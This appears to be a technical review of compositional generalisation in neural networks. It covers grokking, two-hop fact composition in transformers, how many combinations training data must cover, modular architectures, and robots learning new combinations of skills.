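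*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking became weaker as the number of inputs in modular addition increased from two to five.

### Combining tasks in modular arithmetic

Filling gaps in an addition table tests one operation on new inputs. *Learning to grok* (2024) gets closer to skill combination by using a family of tasks of the form z = ax + by mod p, where each pair (a, b) defines a different task. The model sees worked examples in its prompt but not the values of a and b. Suppose p = 7 and the prompt shows that x = 1, y = 1 gives 5, while x = 2, y = 1 gives 0. Increasing x by 1 adds 2 (because 5 + 2 = 7, which is 0 mod 7), so a = 2 and b = 3. For x = 3, y = 2, the answer is 12 mod 7, or 5.

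The model is tested on tasks defined by pairs (a, b) that were not in training. According to *Learning to grok*, it first learns to solve its training tasks and later, if there are enough different ones, develops a general solution by combining them. This is possible because the answer for (2, 3) is the sum of the answers for (2, 1) and (0, 2). The model could therefore memorise individual answers or whole tasks, and seeing many answers for a few tasks may not help it with new tasks.

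*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), which uses the same kind of tasks, selects its training tasks partly by design. It changes only one of a and b at a time, so that the model can build on what it has already learned. A model's success with new pairs may therefore depend on how the training tasks were selected as well as on long training.

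Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, looked for a similar progression in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The models first memorised sequences, then handled new sequences of the same kind, and finally, between about 15,000 and 35,000 steps, improved on new combinations of familiar rules. Liu links these stages to layer specialisation, meaning how far each layer's attention depends on the structure of the sequence. The only evidence for this link is that the changes happened at similar times, and in one type of transformer average specialisation even fell during the last stage, while performance on new combinations improved.

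### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, whereas the division network trained on its examples about 110,000 times. With so much new text, training and test loss should stay close overall, as they did for five-digit addition with new problems. To show that a sudden gain in a language model's ability is grokking, researchers would therefore have to show that, before the gain, the model had already memorised the relevant examples but still failed on similar new ones.

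Grokking could still happen for particular skills. A model may see only a few examples of a rare skill, but many copies of each. Fine-tuning can also repeat a small dataset many times. Researchers have reported grokking in transformers trained to link two facts. But Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect less dramatic changes in language models. Grokking on arithmetic depends on a gap between a memorising solution that is fast to learn but inefficient and a general solution that is slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. Language draws on many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably vary widely in speed and efficiency. Their separate jumps could then average out to a smooth curve, as in Michaud's model of skill learning.

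A test for grokking in pretraining would therefore have to follow particular skills or groups of examples. Test questions that resemble nothing in the pretraining text are also difficult to find. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by monitoring the change from memorisation to generalisation without test questions.

The question matters in practice because developers are running short of high-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training much longer on the same text might lead to a general solution without new data. The small experiments show that this is possible in principle, but some networks never got beyond memorisation in the time allowed, and a small reduction in data greatly delayed generalisation. Model size may also matter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time a model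 needs to memorise and the time it needs to generalise. A large language model that can memorise repeated text quickly might therefore need a great deal of computation to find a more general solution, if it found one at all.

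## How transformers combine two facts without writing down the first

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model needs two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the facts, and each lookup is a hop. If the model answers immediately, it has one forward pass, in which the prompt goes through the layers from first to last. It has to identify Lennon in one layer and look up his spouse in a later one, because information never flows back to earlier layers.

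### Looking for John Lennon inside the network

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) searched for the bridge entity in six models with about 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the words "Imagine" or "the performer of", since it might simply associate the song with Ono. They then copied the network's activity at the last token of "Imagine" from one layer into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the activity represented. If the model described John Lennon, it had completed the first hop by that layer.

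This method revealed the bridge entity for 46–75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. In the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared between layers 5 and 9 on average. The final answer first appeared at the end of the prompt, between layers 13 and 17 on average, which is consistent with the models doing two lookups in sequence.

Models sometimes fail a two-hop question even though they know both facts. Biran and colleagues suspected that in these cases the first hop finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they copied activity from a later layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue, so that the model could use its earlier layers again. For 32–66% of the failed questions, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some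 of these successes may be luck. The evidence that the first hop finishes late is weaker, because the bridge entity appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in only four of the six models, and the largest difference was three layers.

### Training on invented facts

To control which facts appeared in combination, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to a random entity, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. Two facts can join if the first ends where the second begins:

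(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) → (h, r₁, r₂, t)

With h as "Imagine", r₁ as "performer" and r₂ as "spouse", b is Lennon and t is Ono.

Training included every atomic fact, but the composed facts in training were built from only 95% of them. One test used new pairings of facts from that 95%, and another paired facts from the remaining 5%, which had appeared only on their own. Wang and colleagues call the first test in-distribution, although it also uses held-out combinations of known facts.

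In one run, the training data had 7.2 composed facts for every connected atomic fact. An eight-layer network learned over 99% of the training facts in about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new pairings had not exceeded 9.2% by then. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a delay known as grokking. On pairs of isolated facts, the network showed no sign of success even after 2 million steps. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

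### The ratio of composed to atomic facts

The composed-to-atomic ratio, φ, is the number of composed training facts divided by the number of connected atomic facts. Networks generalised faster when φ was higher. At φ = 18, accuracy on new pairings reached 96.7% before training accuracy had levelled off, so the delay between memorisation and generalisation almost disappeared. When Wang and colleagues held φ at 9 and changed the number of entities, the timing of generalisation relative to memorisation stayed about the same.

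They present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, which Varma and colleagues had tested on modular addition, but the two results are compatible. Unlike the general circuit for addition, a circuit that combines facts has to store all the facts, so adding entities increases the storage needed for both memorising and combining. For each atomic fact, memorising requires storing 1 + φ facts, while the combining circuit stores at most two copies of the atomic fact. At φ = 7.2, memorising therefore stores 8.2 facts per atomic fact, compared with at most 2 for the combining circuit, regardless of the number of entities.

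In this world, φ also measures coverage. Each connected fact can be followed by about 19 others, so the highest possible φ is about 19. Training at φ = 7.2 covers about 38% of the possible pairings, and training at φ = 18 covers about 95%. The network that generalised with almost no delay had therefore trained on nearly every pairing, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of coverage.

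### A circuit that needs two copies

Wang and colleagues located the circuit by replacing activity at one point in the network with activity from a slightly different question, then checking whether the answer changed. In the first five layers, the network looks up the first fact, stores the bridge entity at the position of r₁, and carries r₂ forward. The last three layers use the bridge entity and r₂ to look up the second fact.

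The bridge entity was already visible at the start of grokking, but it had little effect on the answer. Its effect grew as accuracy on new pairings rose. The model therefore seems to be learning mainly the second hop in the late part of training.

The circuit also explains the failure on isolated facts. A network can answer "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" with the fact stored only in its lower layers. To use the same fact as a second hop, it needs a copy in the upper layers, and training creates that copy only if the fact appears as a second hop in composed examples. With isolated facts, the network still found the bridge entity but could not complete the second hop.

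If this explanation is right, the problem should disappear in tasks where both lookups can happen in the same layers. Wang and colleagues tested this with comparisons, such as which of two entities is older. The network learned to look up both ages in its lower layers and compare them in its upper ones. After grokking, it could compare entities whose ages had appeared in training only as isolated facts. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the same type of network succeeded when it didn't need a second copy of the facts.

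Another remedy is to share weights between the lower and upper layers, so that both have access to the same facts. Wang and colleagues shared weights between the first four and last four layers. The network then began to combine isolated facts, though much later than it learned new pairings of connected facts.

### Which fact can be isolated

In Wang's test, both facts were isolated. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the same kind of data but varied separately whether each fact was isolated. The network eventually improved on questions whose first fact was isolated, but it kept failing when the second fact was isolated.

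Zhang and colleagues also argued that when the network answers a question about one fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. As evidence, they showed that a linear formula could predict the network's final activity from its activity at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. They then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, using internal activity as input instead of words. This substantially improved performance on the questions the network had failed, although the extra training contained no composed questions.

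Sharing weights makes the extra stage unnecessary. A looped transformer runs its output through the same layers again, so the layers that process "John Lennon" as a word also process him as an intermediate answer. Zhang and colleagues tested one loop on invented facts and on natural-language questions from Wikidata5M, a collection of real-world facts:

| Network and data | New pairing | First fact isolated | Second fact isolated | Both isolated |
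|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

These are large gains, since the standard network failed almost completely on invented facts. However, looping did not remove the difference between the two hops, and these experiments do not show how much looping would help a large model trained on ordinary text.

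### Whether grokking produces a different circuit

Grokking takes many training steps, so He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether better data could produce the same circuit sooner. They used transformers with shared weights. With training like Wang's, a network fitted its training facts after about 100,000 steps. About 200,000 steps later, it consistently found the bridge entity in questions with isolated facts, but it answered those questions reliably only after about a million steps in total.

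The researchers then added examples that combined each of these facts with a connected one, using it as the first hop in some examples and the second in others. Within 300,000 steps, the network answered the held-out questions correctly, and the bridge entity was visible whenever it did. He and colleagues conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks use the same path, and that long training mainly connects more facts to it. But the added examples made the test easier, because the facts were no longer isolated and only their pairing was new.

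He and colleagues' claim that the path already exists early in training seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the network at first mostly memorises. The teams used different architectures and evidence. He and colleagues relied mainly on whether the bridge entity was visible, whereas Wang and colleagues also measured its effect on the answer. In Wang's network, the bridge entity was visible long before it had much effect, so visibility alone can't settle the question.

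A rise in accuracy long after memorisation does not guarantee that a network has formed a bridge-entity circuit. When He and colleagues added examples only for the second hop, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but no bridge entity was visible inside the network when it answered correctly. They call this "fake grokking". The network also did worse at combining newly learned facts with old ones.

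Even networks with the intended circuit had trouble with new facts. After further training on 2,000 new facts, the networks could quickly use one as the first hop. When the new fact came second, they often found the bridge entity but not the answer. They needed another long period of training or many more examples to use new facts in the second hop. Sharing weights therefore does not make every new fact immediately available to both hops.

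### The identity bridge

Training a network to return an entity unchanged, such as "Lennon" for "Lennon", can also help. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained networks on single facts and added examples in which each bridge entity is both the input and the correct output. Without these examples, the networks failed on two-hop questions. With them, the networks answered almost all two-hop questions correctly when there was one type of first relation, even though the training data still contained no composed examples.

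This looks like a counterexample to the claim that the second fact must appear in compositions. To find out how the networks did it, Lin and colleagues studied a simplified model that adds up scores from a table W, which has a row for each input word and a column for each possible answer:

score(Ono) = W(Imagine, Ono) + W(performer, Ono) + W(spouse, Ono)

Training on the first fact raises the score for Lennon in the row for "Imagine". In the row for "Lennon", the identity example raises the score for Lennon and the second fact raises the score for Ono. Ordinary training favours tables whose rows share a simple structure. Because both rows now have a high score for Lennon, the row for "Imagine" also gains a high score for Ono. The row for "spouse" favours spouses over performers, so Ono gets the highest score. The model has associated the song directly with Ono, without a second lookup.

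This shortcut becomes less reliable as the number of relations grows. Suppose one relation leads Ann to X and Bob to Y, while another leads Ann to Y and Bob to X. No set of added scores can get all four answers right. In the experiments, accuracy fell as the number of first relations rose from one to nine, in the simplified model and in GPT-2-style transformers. Llama-, Qwen- and Gemma-style networks showed the same decline. A correct answer to a held-out two-hop question therefore does not prove that the model took two steps.

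### The cost of more hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the task to chains of three and four facts. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on 500 invented people with 20 relations. All the single facts were in training, along with a random sample of composed questions. The researchers then increased the sample in large steps until accuracy on other questions passed 80%:

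| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest successful sample | Share of possible questions | Accuracy with half that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | not reported |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 6.3% |

Each extra hop required ten times as many examples but multiplied the number of possible questions by twenty, so the model needed a smaller share of them. The variety of relations is the main reason the model needs so much data. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. Training on shorter chains before longer ones also reduced the amount of data needed, although it still rose with each hop.

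Some of the extra data may have compensated for short training. These models trained for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four hops, whereas Wang's network needed hundreds of thousands of steps to generalise at φ = 7.2. Longer training would not remove the need for more layers. The models found each bridge entity in a deeper layer than the last, and Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound suggesting that the necessary depth grows with the number of hops.

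### New facts in large language models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether large models learn a general way of combining facts in pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on invented facts. For example, the models learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also included worked two-hop questions for 450 cases, but only the single facts for another 243.

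When asked where Russ's spouse was born, all four models did well if they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance if they had to answer at once, even though they could recall both facts. Differences in data explain much of the contrast with Wang's success on new pairings. The facts in the 243 test cases were isolated, and even the worked cases had fewer composed facts than atomic ones.

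The models could combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. The new fact comes first and the familiar one second, the order that also worked for Zhang and for He. Pretraining text probably mentions Python's creator in many contexts, which may have made the fact usable as a second hop, but Balesni and colleagues could not check this.

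Llama still failed at two-hop questions when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the right layers. They trained its early layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second, then trained the whole network on two-hop questions. If the order of storage were the only problem, even ordinary training should have produced about 50% accuracy, because half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Zhang's explanation suggests that the later layers, which learned Hay's birthplace from text that named her, may not have been able to use the first hop's representation of her.

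### When models bypass the intermediate answer

A pretrained model may answer a two-step question correctly without computing the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate answers in Llama 3 3B on 12 of their two-step tasks. When the model correctly gave the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite usually appeared in its layers first, but when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. In 82% of all cases, the intermediate answer was either clearly present or almost absent.

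They also tested whether the visible intermediate answers affected the model's output. In the translation tasks, they inserted activity from a question about another word, and the output shifted towards the opposite of that word. The shift was smaller on tasks about companies, but in both kinds of task it was larger when an intermediate answer was visible. So the model seems to use the intermediate answer in at least some cases.

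Whether a transformer goes through an intermediate answer depends partly on how it represents words. For some tasks, adding the same vector to the representation of any input gives a result close to the representation of its answer. The better this worked for a task, the less often an intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). The relation was weaker (r² = 0.30) with another method of reading the network's activity, so its strength is uncertain. Whether an intermediate answer appeared was also only weakly related to accuracy.

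Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity much more consistently than Khandelwal and Pavlick did, and the prompts may explain part of the difference. In Biran and colleagues' study, the prompts named both relations ("the spouse of the performer of"). Khandelwal and Pavlick instead gave ten pairs of inputs and answers without naming the steps, to avoid pushing the model towards the two-step route. Training data may also differ in how often films appear near their directors' birth years, but neither study measured this. Lin and colleagues cite 2026 work in which the final answer could become readable in earlier layers than the bridge entity. This is hard to reconcile with two lookups in sequence, and the conflict is unresolved.

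Which route a model uses matters most for new questions. A direct association between a film and its director's birth year does not help answer where the director went to school, but a model that first identifies the director can use any fact it has learned about that person. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the two-step route to generalise better for this reason, but they did not test this.

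## Which combinations the training data must contain

In tests by Yao and colleagues, small transformers had to train on a substantial share of all possible multi-hop questions before they could answer most of the others. A learner can sometimes generalise from far fewer combinations, but only if its assumption about how the parts combine is correct.

### Seven prices that determine sixteen

Suppose a café sells four drinks in four sizes, and every price is an amount for the drink plus an amount for the size, so that f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). A customer has seen seven of the 16 prices:

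| | Small | Medium | Large | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Coffee | 3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Cocoa | 5 | ? | ? | ? |
| Juice | 6 | ? | ? | ? |

Three of these prices are enough to work out the price of a large cocoa:

f(cocoa, large) = f(cocoa, small) + f(tea, large) − f(tea, small) = 5 + 4 − 2 = 7

The amounts for tea and for small cancel, which leaves u(cocoa) + v(large). The same calculation fills the other eight gaps.

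Six prices would not be enough. There are eight unknown amounts, but raising all the drink amounts by 1 and lowering all the size amounts by 1 changes no price, so the table depends on seven independent numbers. In general, two attributes with m and n values need m + n − 1 combinations. With 100 values each, that is 199 of the 10,000 possible combinations.

The seven known prices must also form a connected graph, in which each drink and each size is a dot and each known price is a line joining its drink to its size. The customer can then work out the price of any drink in any size by following a path between the two dots, alternately adding and subtracting the prices along it. If the customer instead knows all four prices for tea and coffee in small and medium, and three of the four for cocoa and juice in large and jumbo, these seven prices include every drink and size, but the graph is in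 two pieces. Raising the amounts for cocoa and juice by 1 and lowering those for large and jumbo by 1 leaves all seven known prices unchanged but makes a small cocoa more expensive, so the known prices cannot determine what a small cocoa costs.

The inference also fails if the attributes interact, so that f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + w(a, b). If the café takes 2 off a large cocoa, the true price is 5, but the calculation still gives 7. The discount doesn't affect any other price, so the customer can learn about it only by seeing the price of a large cocoa. If every pair has its own unpredictable interaction, the customer has to see all 16 prices.

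A regular interaction is easier to learn, but the customer has to know or discover its form. If the café multiplies the two amounts instead of adding them, a large cocoa costs 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. The seven known prices fit both rules. An eighth price could distinguish the two rules, since a medium coffee costs 4 under addition and 4.50 under multiplication.

### A guarantee when the rule is known

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, extend this reasoning to outputs as complex as images. In their example, an image contains two simple figures, and five numbers describe each figure's position, shape, size and colour. They write the image as

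f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the two descriptions, φ₁ and φ₂ draw the figures separately, and C lays one drawing over the other. In the café, u and v play the part of φ₁ and φ₂, and C is addition.

Their theorem assumes that the model already has the right C and only has to learn to draw the figures. Every value of each component in the test must also occur in training, which they call compositional support. The training images must also reveal each component completely, which is called sufficient support. If one figure covers part of another, training must include images in which the front figure is elsewhere, so that every pixel of the back figure is visible at least once. Given some smoothness conditions and one starting point where the model's drawings are correct, a model that fits the training distribution perfectly draws every combination correctly. The proof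 is a continuous version of the café calculation. It derives how the image changes as one component changes, then adds up those changes from the starting point.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with 100,000 training images in which one figure varied while the other stayed almost fixed, like the first row and column of the price table. They used R² to measure how well a network reproduced images. R² is 1 for a perfect match and negative when the network does worse than always guessing the average image. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on new images of the same kind, but −0.50 across all combinations. A network of similar size with the overlay rule built in scored 0.95 across all combinations. The ordinary network reached 0.93 when its training images came from the whole range of combinations, so it was large enough for the task.

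Breaking the conditions reduced the score of the network with the built-in rule. R² fell to about 0.90 when some positions never appeared in training, with errors exactly at those positions, and to 0.59 when the figures always overlapped too much. However, the theorem does not rule out success under other conditions. A version that handled transparency did not meet the sufficient-support condition but still reached an R² of 0.98.

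The main limitation is that the researchers have to supply the rule for combining parts. They acknowledge that in language this rule is unknown and a model would have to learn it. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) makes a similar point about this result and the one in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023). Constraining how a network combines its modules can guarantee that the modules specialise and that the network handles new combinations, but it also severely limits which tasks the network can learn.

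### What a model infers without the rule

Lippl and Stachenfeld instead ask what a model does with new combinations when there are no restrictions on how it combines the parts. They study kernel models, which compute a fixed set of features from the input and learn only how to weight them. Very wide networks in the lazy regime, where training barely changes the features, behave approximately like kernel models. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

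For a pair of components that occurred together in training, the model's output is f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b). The last term lets the model memorise any training answer, including the café's discount. For a new pair, this term is absent, so the model can only add f₁(a) and f₂(b). With three components, the model can also use a term for any two that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this behaviour conjunction-wise additivity.

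Their result rules out some basic kinds of reasoning. Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that a model must give a high score to pairs from the same group. It must then give high scores to the new pairs (A, C) and (D, F) and low scores to the new pairs (A, F) and (D, C). But if each score is a sum of one term for each item, the two high scores and the two low scores have the same total, f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F). A kernel model therefore cannot learn from "A matches B" and "B matches C" that A matches C. It can, however, learn from "A ranks above B" and "B ranks above C" that A ranks above C, because the difference between two ranks is a sum of one term for each item.

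Even when the task is additive and the training pairs determine every answer, training may find the wrong solution. In one task, each component stands for a number from −4 to 4, and the target is the sum of the two. Training contains every pair in which at least one number comes from a chosen set of p numbers with an average of zero. On the remaining pairs, the model answers m(v₁ + v₂) instead of v₁ + v₂, where

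m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the features represent each single component. It reaches its maximum of ½ when the features represent no pairs at all, and m is then 1. With S = 0.4 and only the pairs that include 0 in training (p = 1), m is 0.67, so the model answers 4 when asked for 3 + 3. These 17 pairs, out of 81, correspond to the first row and column of the price table, so they contain all the necessary information. But training favours small weights, so it spreads each answer over the single components and the memorised pair. A new pair has no memorised part. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Training on more pairs reduces it. With p = 4, training includes 56 of the 81 pairs and m rises to 0.89.

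They found the same distortion in three types of deep network that added values represented by pairs of photographs or handwritten digits. The networks' answers for new pairs were too close to zero, and this error shrank as training included more pairs.

An unlucky choice of held-out combinations can harm generalisation more than a memorisation leak. In another task, the model must answer category 1 or 2 based on one of two pictures, and a signal indicates which picture counts. The hardest version leaves out of training every case in which the first picture indicates 2 and the second indicates 1. Among the remaining cases, the answer is 1 two-thirds of the time when the first picture counts, and 2 two-thirds of the time when the second counts. A model can therefore get most training examples right by using only the signal, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer in every held-out case. The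 deep networks scored below chance on these cases, but above chance when training left out fewer combinations.

The theory does not cover networks that substantially change their features during training, and Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other ways of learning could overcome its limits. They also did not test large language models.

### More combinations or more images

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) compared the effects of adding more images and adding more combinations to the training data for image recognition. They trained a standard vision network, ResNet-50, to name two attributes of each image, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has n values, and each value occurs in training with k values of the other attribute, so training covers nk of the n² combinations.

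With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones, even with four times as many training images. This is an extreme case. If all circles are red, all squares blue and all hearts green, a network can identify the shape from its colour, and more pictures of red circles cannot correct this. With k = 2, digit recognition on one dataset still fell by about 78% on new combinations, but orientation recognition on another fell by only 3%.

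Training on more of the combinations greatly improved accuracy on the rest. Accuracy reached 60–80% when training covered 25–75% of the combinations, and exceeded 90% on most datasets when coverage was above 75%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues deliberately favoured the networks by using the test combinations to choose the best saved copy of each one.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for image generation. The diffusion models drew four shapes in eight colours (32 combinations). The researchers fixed the total number of training images at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 and varied how many combinations those images covered. At each total, covering more combinations improved accuracy on the held-out ones, even though there were fewer images of each covered combination.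 Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 75% coverage, the models got both shape and colour right for every held-out combination.

Accuracy on held-out combinations also rose with the number of colours each shape was paired with in training. In models trained on about 15,000 images, with four or eight shapes and eight or 16 colours, accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, 59–100% with four, and 100% in every setting with six or more. Okawa and colleagues had found that their diffusion models needed a minimum number of images to learn an attribute, but once a model has enough images of one combination, more images of it seem to add little.

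Some pairs of skills needed much more coverage than others:

| Skills combined | Skill measured | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Position and size | size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Colour and count | count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
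| Size and shape | size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

These models received the same number of images for each combination, so those with higher coverage also had more images in total. The experiment with a fixed total is therefore better evidence that variety itself helps. For shape and count, the models usually drew objects that touched and merged, and training on more combinations did not prevent this.

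Coverage also did not help with values outside the training range. At 75% coverage, the models correctly drew every held-out combination of position and rotation when both values were within range, but drew none correctly when the rotation was outside it. This fits Wiedemer's requirement that every component value appear somewhere in training.

### Representations that add up

Uselis and colleagues also found that at about 25% coverage, a simple linear classifier could already read both attributes from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, provided the classifier was trained on examples of all combinations. The network itself still made many errors on new combinations, so its activity contained the information, but not in a form that worked for unfamiliar pairs.

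Suppose a network represents each image as two numbers, with a red circle at (0, 0), a blue circle at (2, 0) and a red square at (0, 2). A classifier trained on these three images could learn to call an image blue if the first number is above 1 and square if the second number is above 1. If the effects of colour and shape add, the blue square is at (2, 0) + (0, 2) − (0, 0) = (2, 2), and the classifier labels it correctly. But the network might put the blue square at (0.5, 3), and the classifier would then call it red. A new classifier whose training also included blue squares could still separate the colours with a different straight line, so being able to read an attribute from the representation does not guarantee generalisation to unseen combinations.

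Representations that add up in this way are called linearly factored. Uselis and colleagues measured how well a sum of one vector per attribute matched each network's activity, and found that R² exceeded 0.8 only at high coverage, where accuracy on new combinations was also best. They did not change the representations directly while keeping the data the same, so the link between linear factoring and accuracy is a correlation. The vectors for different attributes also came closer to right angles, much like the roles in Smolensky's hand-built code.

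They prove that if representations are perfectly linearly factored and the attribute vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that works for all the others. For n = 10, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. As in the café example, the combinations must also link all the values, because two per value can still form separate groups. In these experiments, however, the network needed most of the combinations to develop a good representation in the first place.

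Pretraining can supply part of that representation. Uselis and colleagues tested vision models pretrained on large image collections, with two combinations per value. The best model for each dataset exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute. CLIP, which learns from images and captions, did best on colour, while DINOv2, which learns from images alone, did best on shape. No model was perfect, and all improved when their classifiers were trained on more combinations.

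### Whether modular architectures help

Another way to get parts that recombine is to give each its own module, a separate section of the network. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model of learning in which the amount of training data an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of independent input dimensions. If the task is a sum of small functions that each depend on only a few dimensions, the amount a suitably modular network needs does not grow with the total number of dimensions. The reason is similar to that in the café example, where learning two lists of four amounts takes fewer examples than learning 16 unrelated prices.

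*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tests the idea on functions of the form χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]. One example is a bell-shaped surface, which a network can compute by squaring each input, adding the squares and applying a final function to the sum. In a network with a separate module for each input, the modules learned quadratic functions, up to a shift and a change of scale, and the network could handle inputs outside the region it trained on.

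In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) found that modules also helped with distorted images. They trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six distortions, such as blurring or inverting the colours, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six distortions. A network with one module for undoing each distortion consistently did better than networks without modules. Training an ordinary network to represent clean and distorted versions of an image in the same way helped only slightly. But the comparison favours the modular network, because the researchers chose the modules to match the distortions in each test image.

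Networks often do not divide the work as intended on their own. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) found groups of weights with distinct functions in ordinary networks, but these groups were not reusable in the way SCAN requires. Boopathy and colleagues state that a modular architecture is not enough, and add a training rule to match the network's modules to those of the task. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that ordinary training finds compositional solutions only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. They remove connections to help networks reach that range.

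Generating modules on demand has not solved the problem either. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes hypernetworks, which produce the parameters of another network instead of storing a separate set for each task. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) trains a hypernetwork on one-dimensional puzzles from a few examples of each transformation. Training covered operations such as mirroring and filling separately, but the network almost never produced an exact answer to puzzles that required a held-out combination of them.

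### Robots and new combinations of learned skills

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A robot had to pick up one of four coloured cubes and put it on one of four coloured plates. The researchers demonstrated only the four tasks in which the colours matched, 50 times each, and tested the models on the other 12.

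Every cube and every plate appeared in the demonstrations, but each cube was only ever put on the plate of its own colour. The graph of these pairings therefore has four separate pieces, and the demonstrations are equally consistent with following the instruction and with matching colours. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, a robot fine-tuned in the ordinary way picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate.

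To break this link, Yang and colleagues developed CRAFT, a training method that keeps the camera image from a demonstration but changes the instruction to a new combination, for example from the blue plate to the green one. No demonstration shows the correct movement for this pairing of image and instruction. CRAFT therefore takes the model's internal representation of the skill it now needs, "place on green", combines it with an image from a demonstration of that skill, and trains the representation to produce the movement in that demonstration.

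In simulation, both methods did well on demonstrated tasks, but their results on new combinations differed greatly:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, two skills | CRAFT, two skills | Ordinary fine-tuning, three skills | CRAFT, three skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| π0 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

The three-skill task added pressing a button. On a real robot with two skills, success on new combinations rose from 9 of 60 attempts to 43 of 60, while both methods succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at demonstrated tasks.

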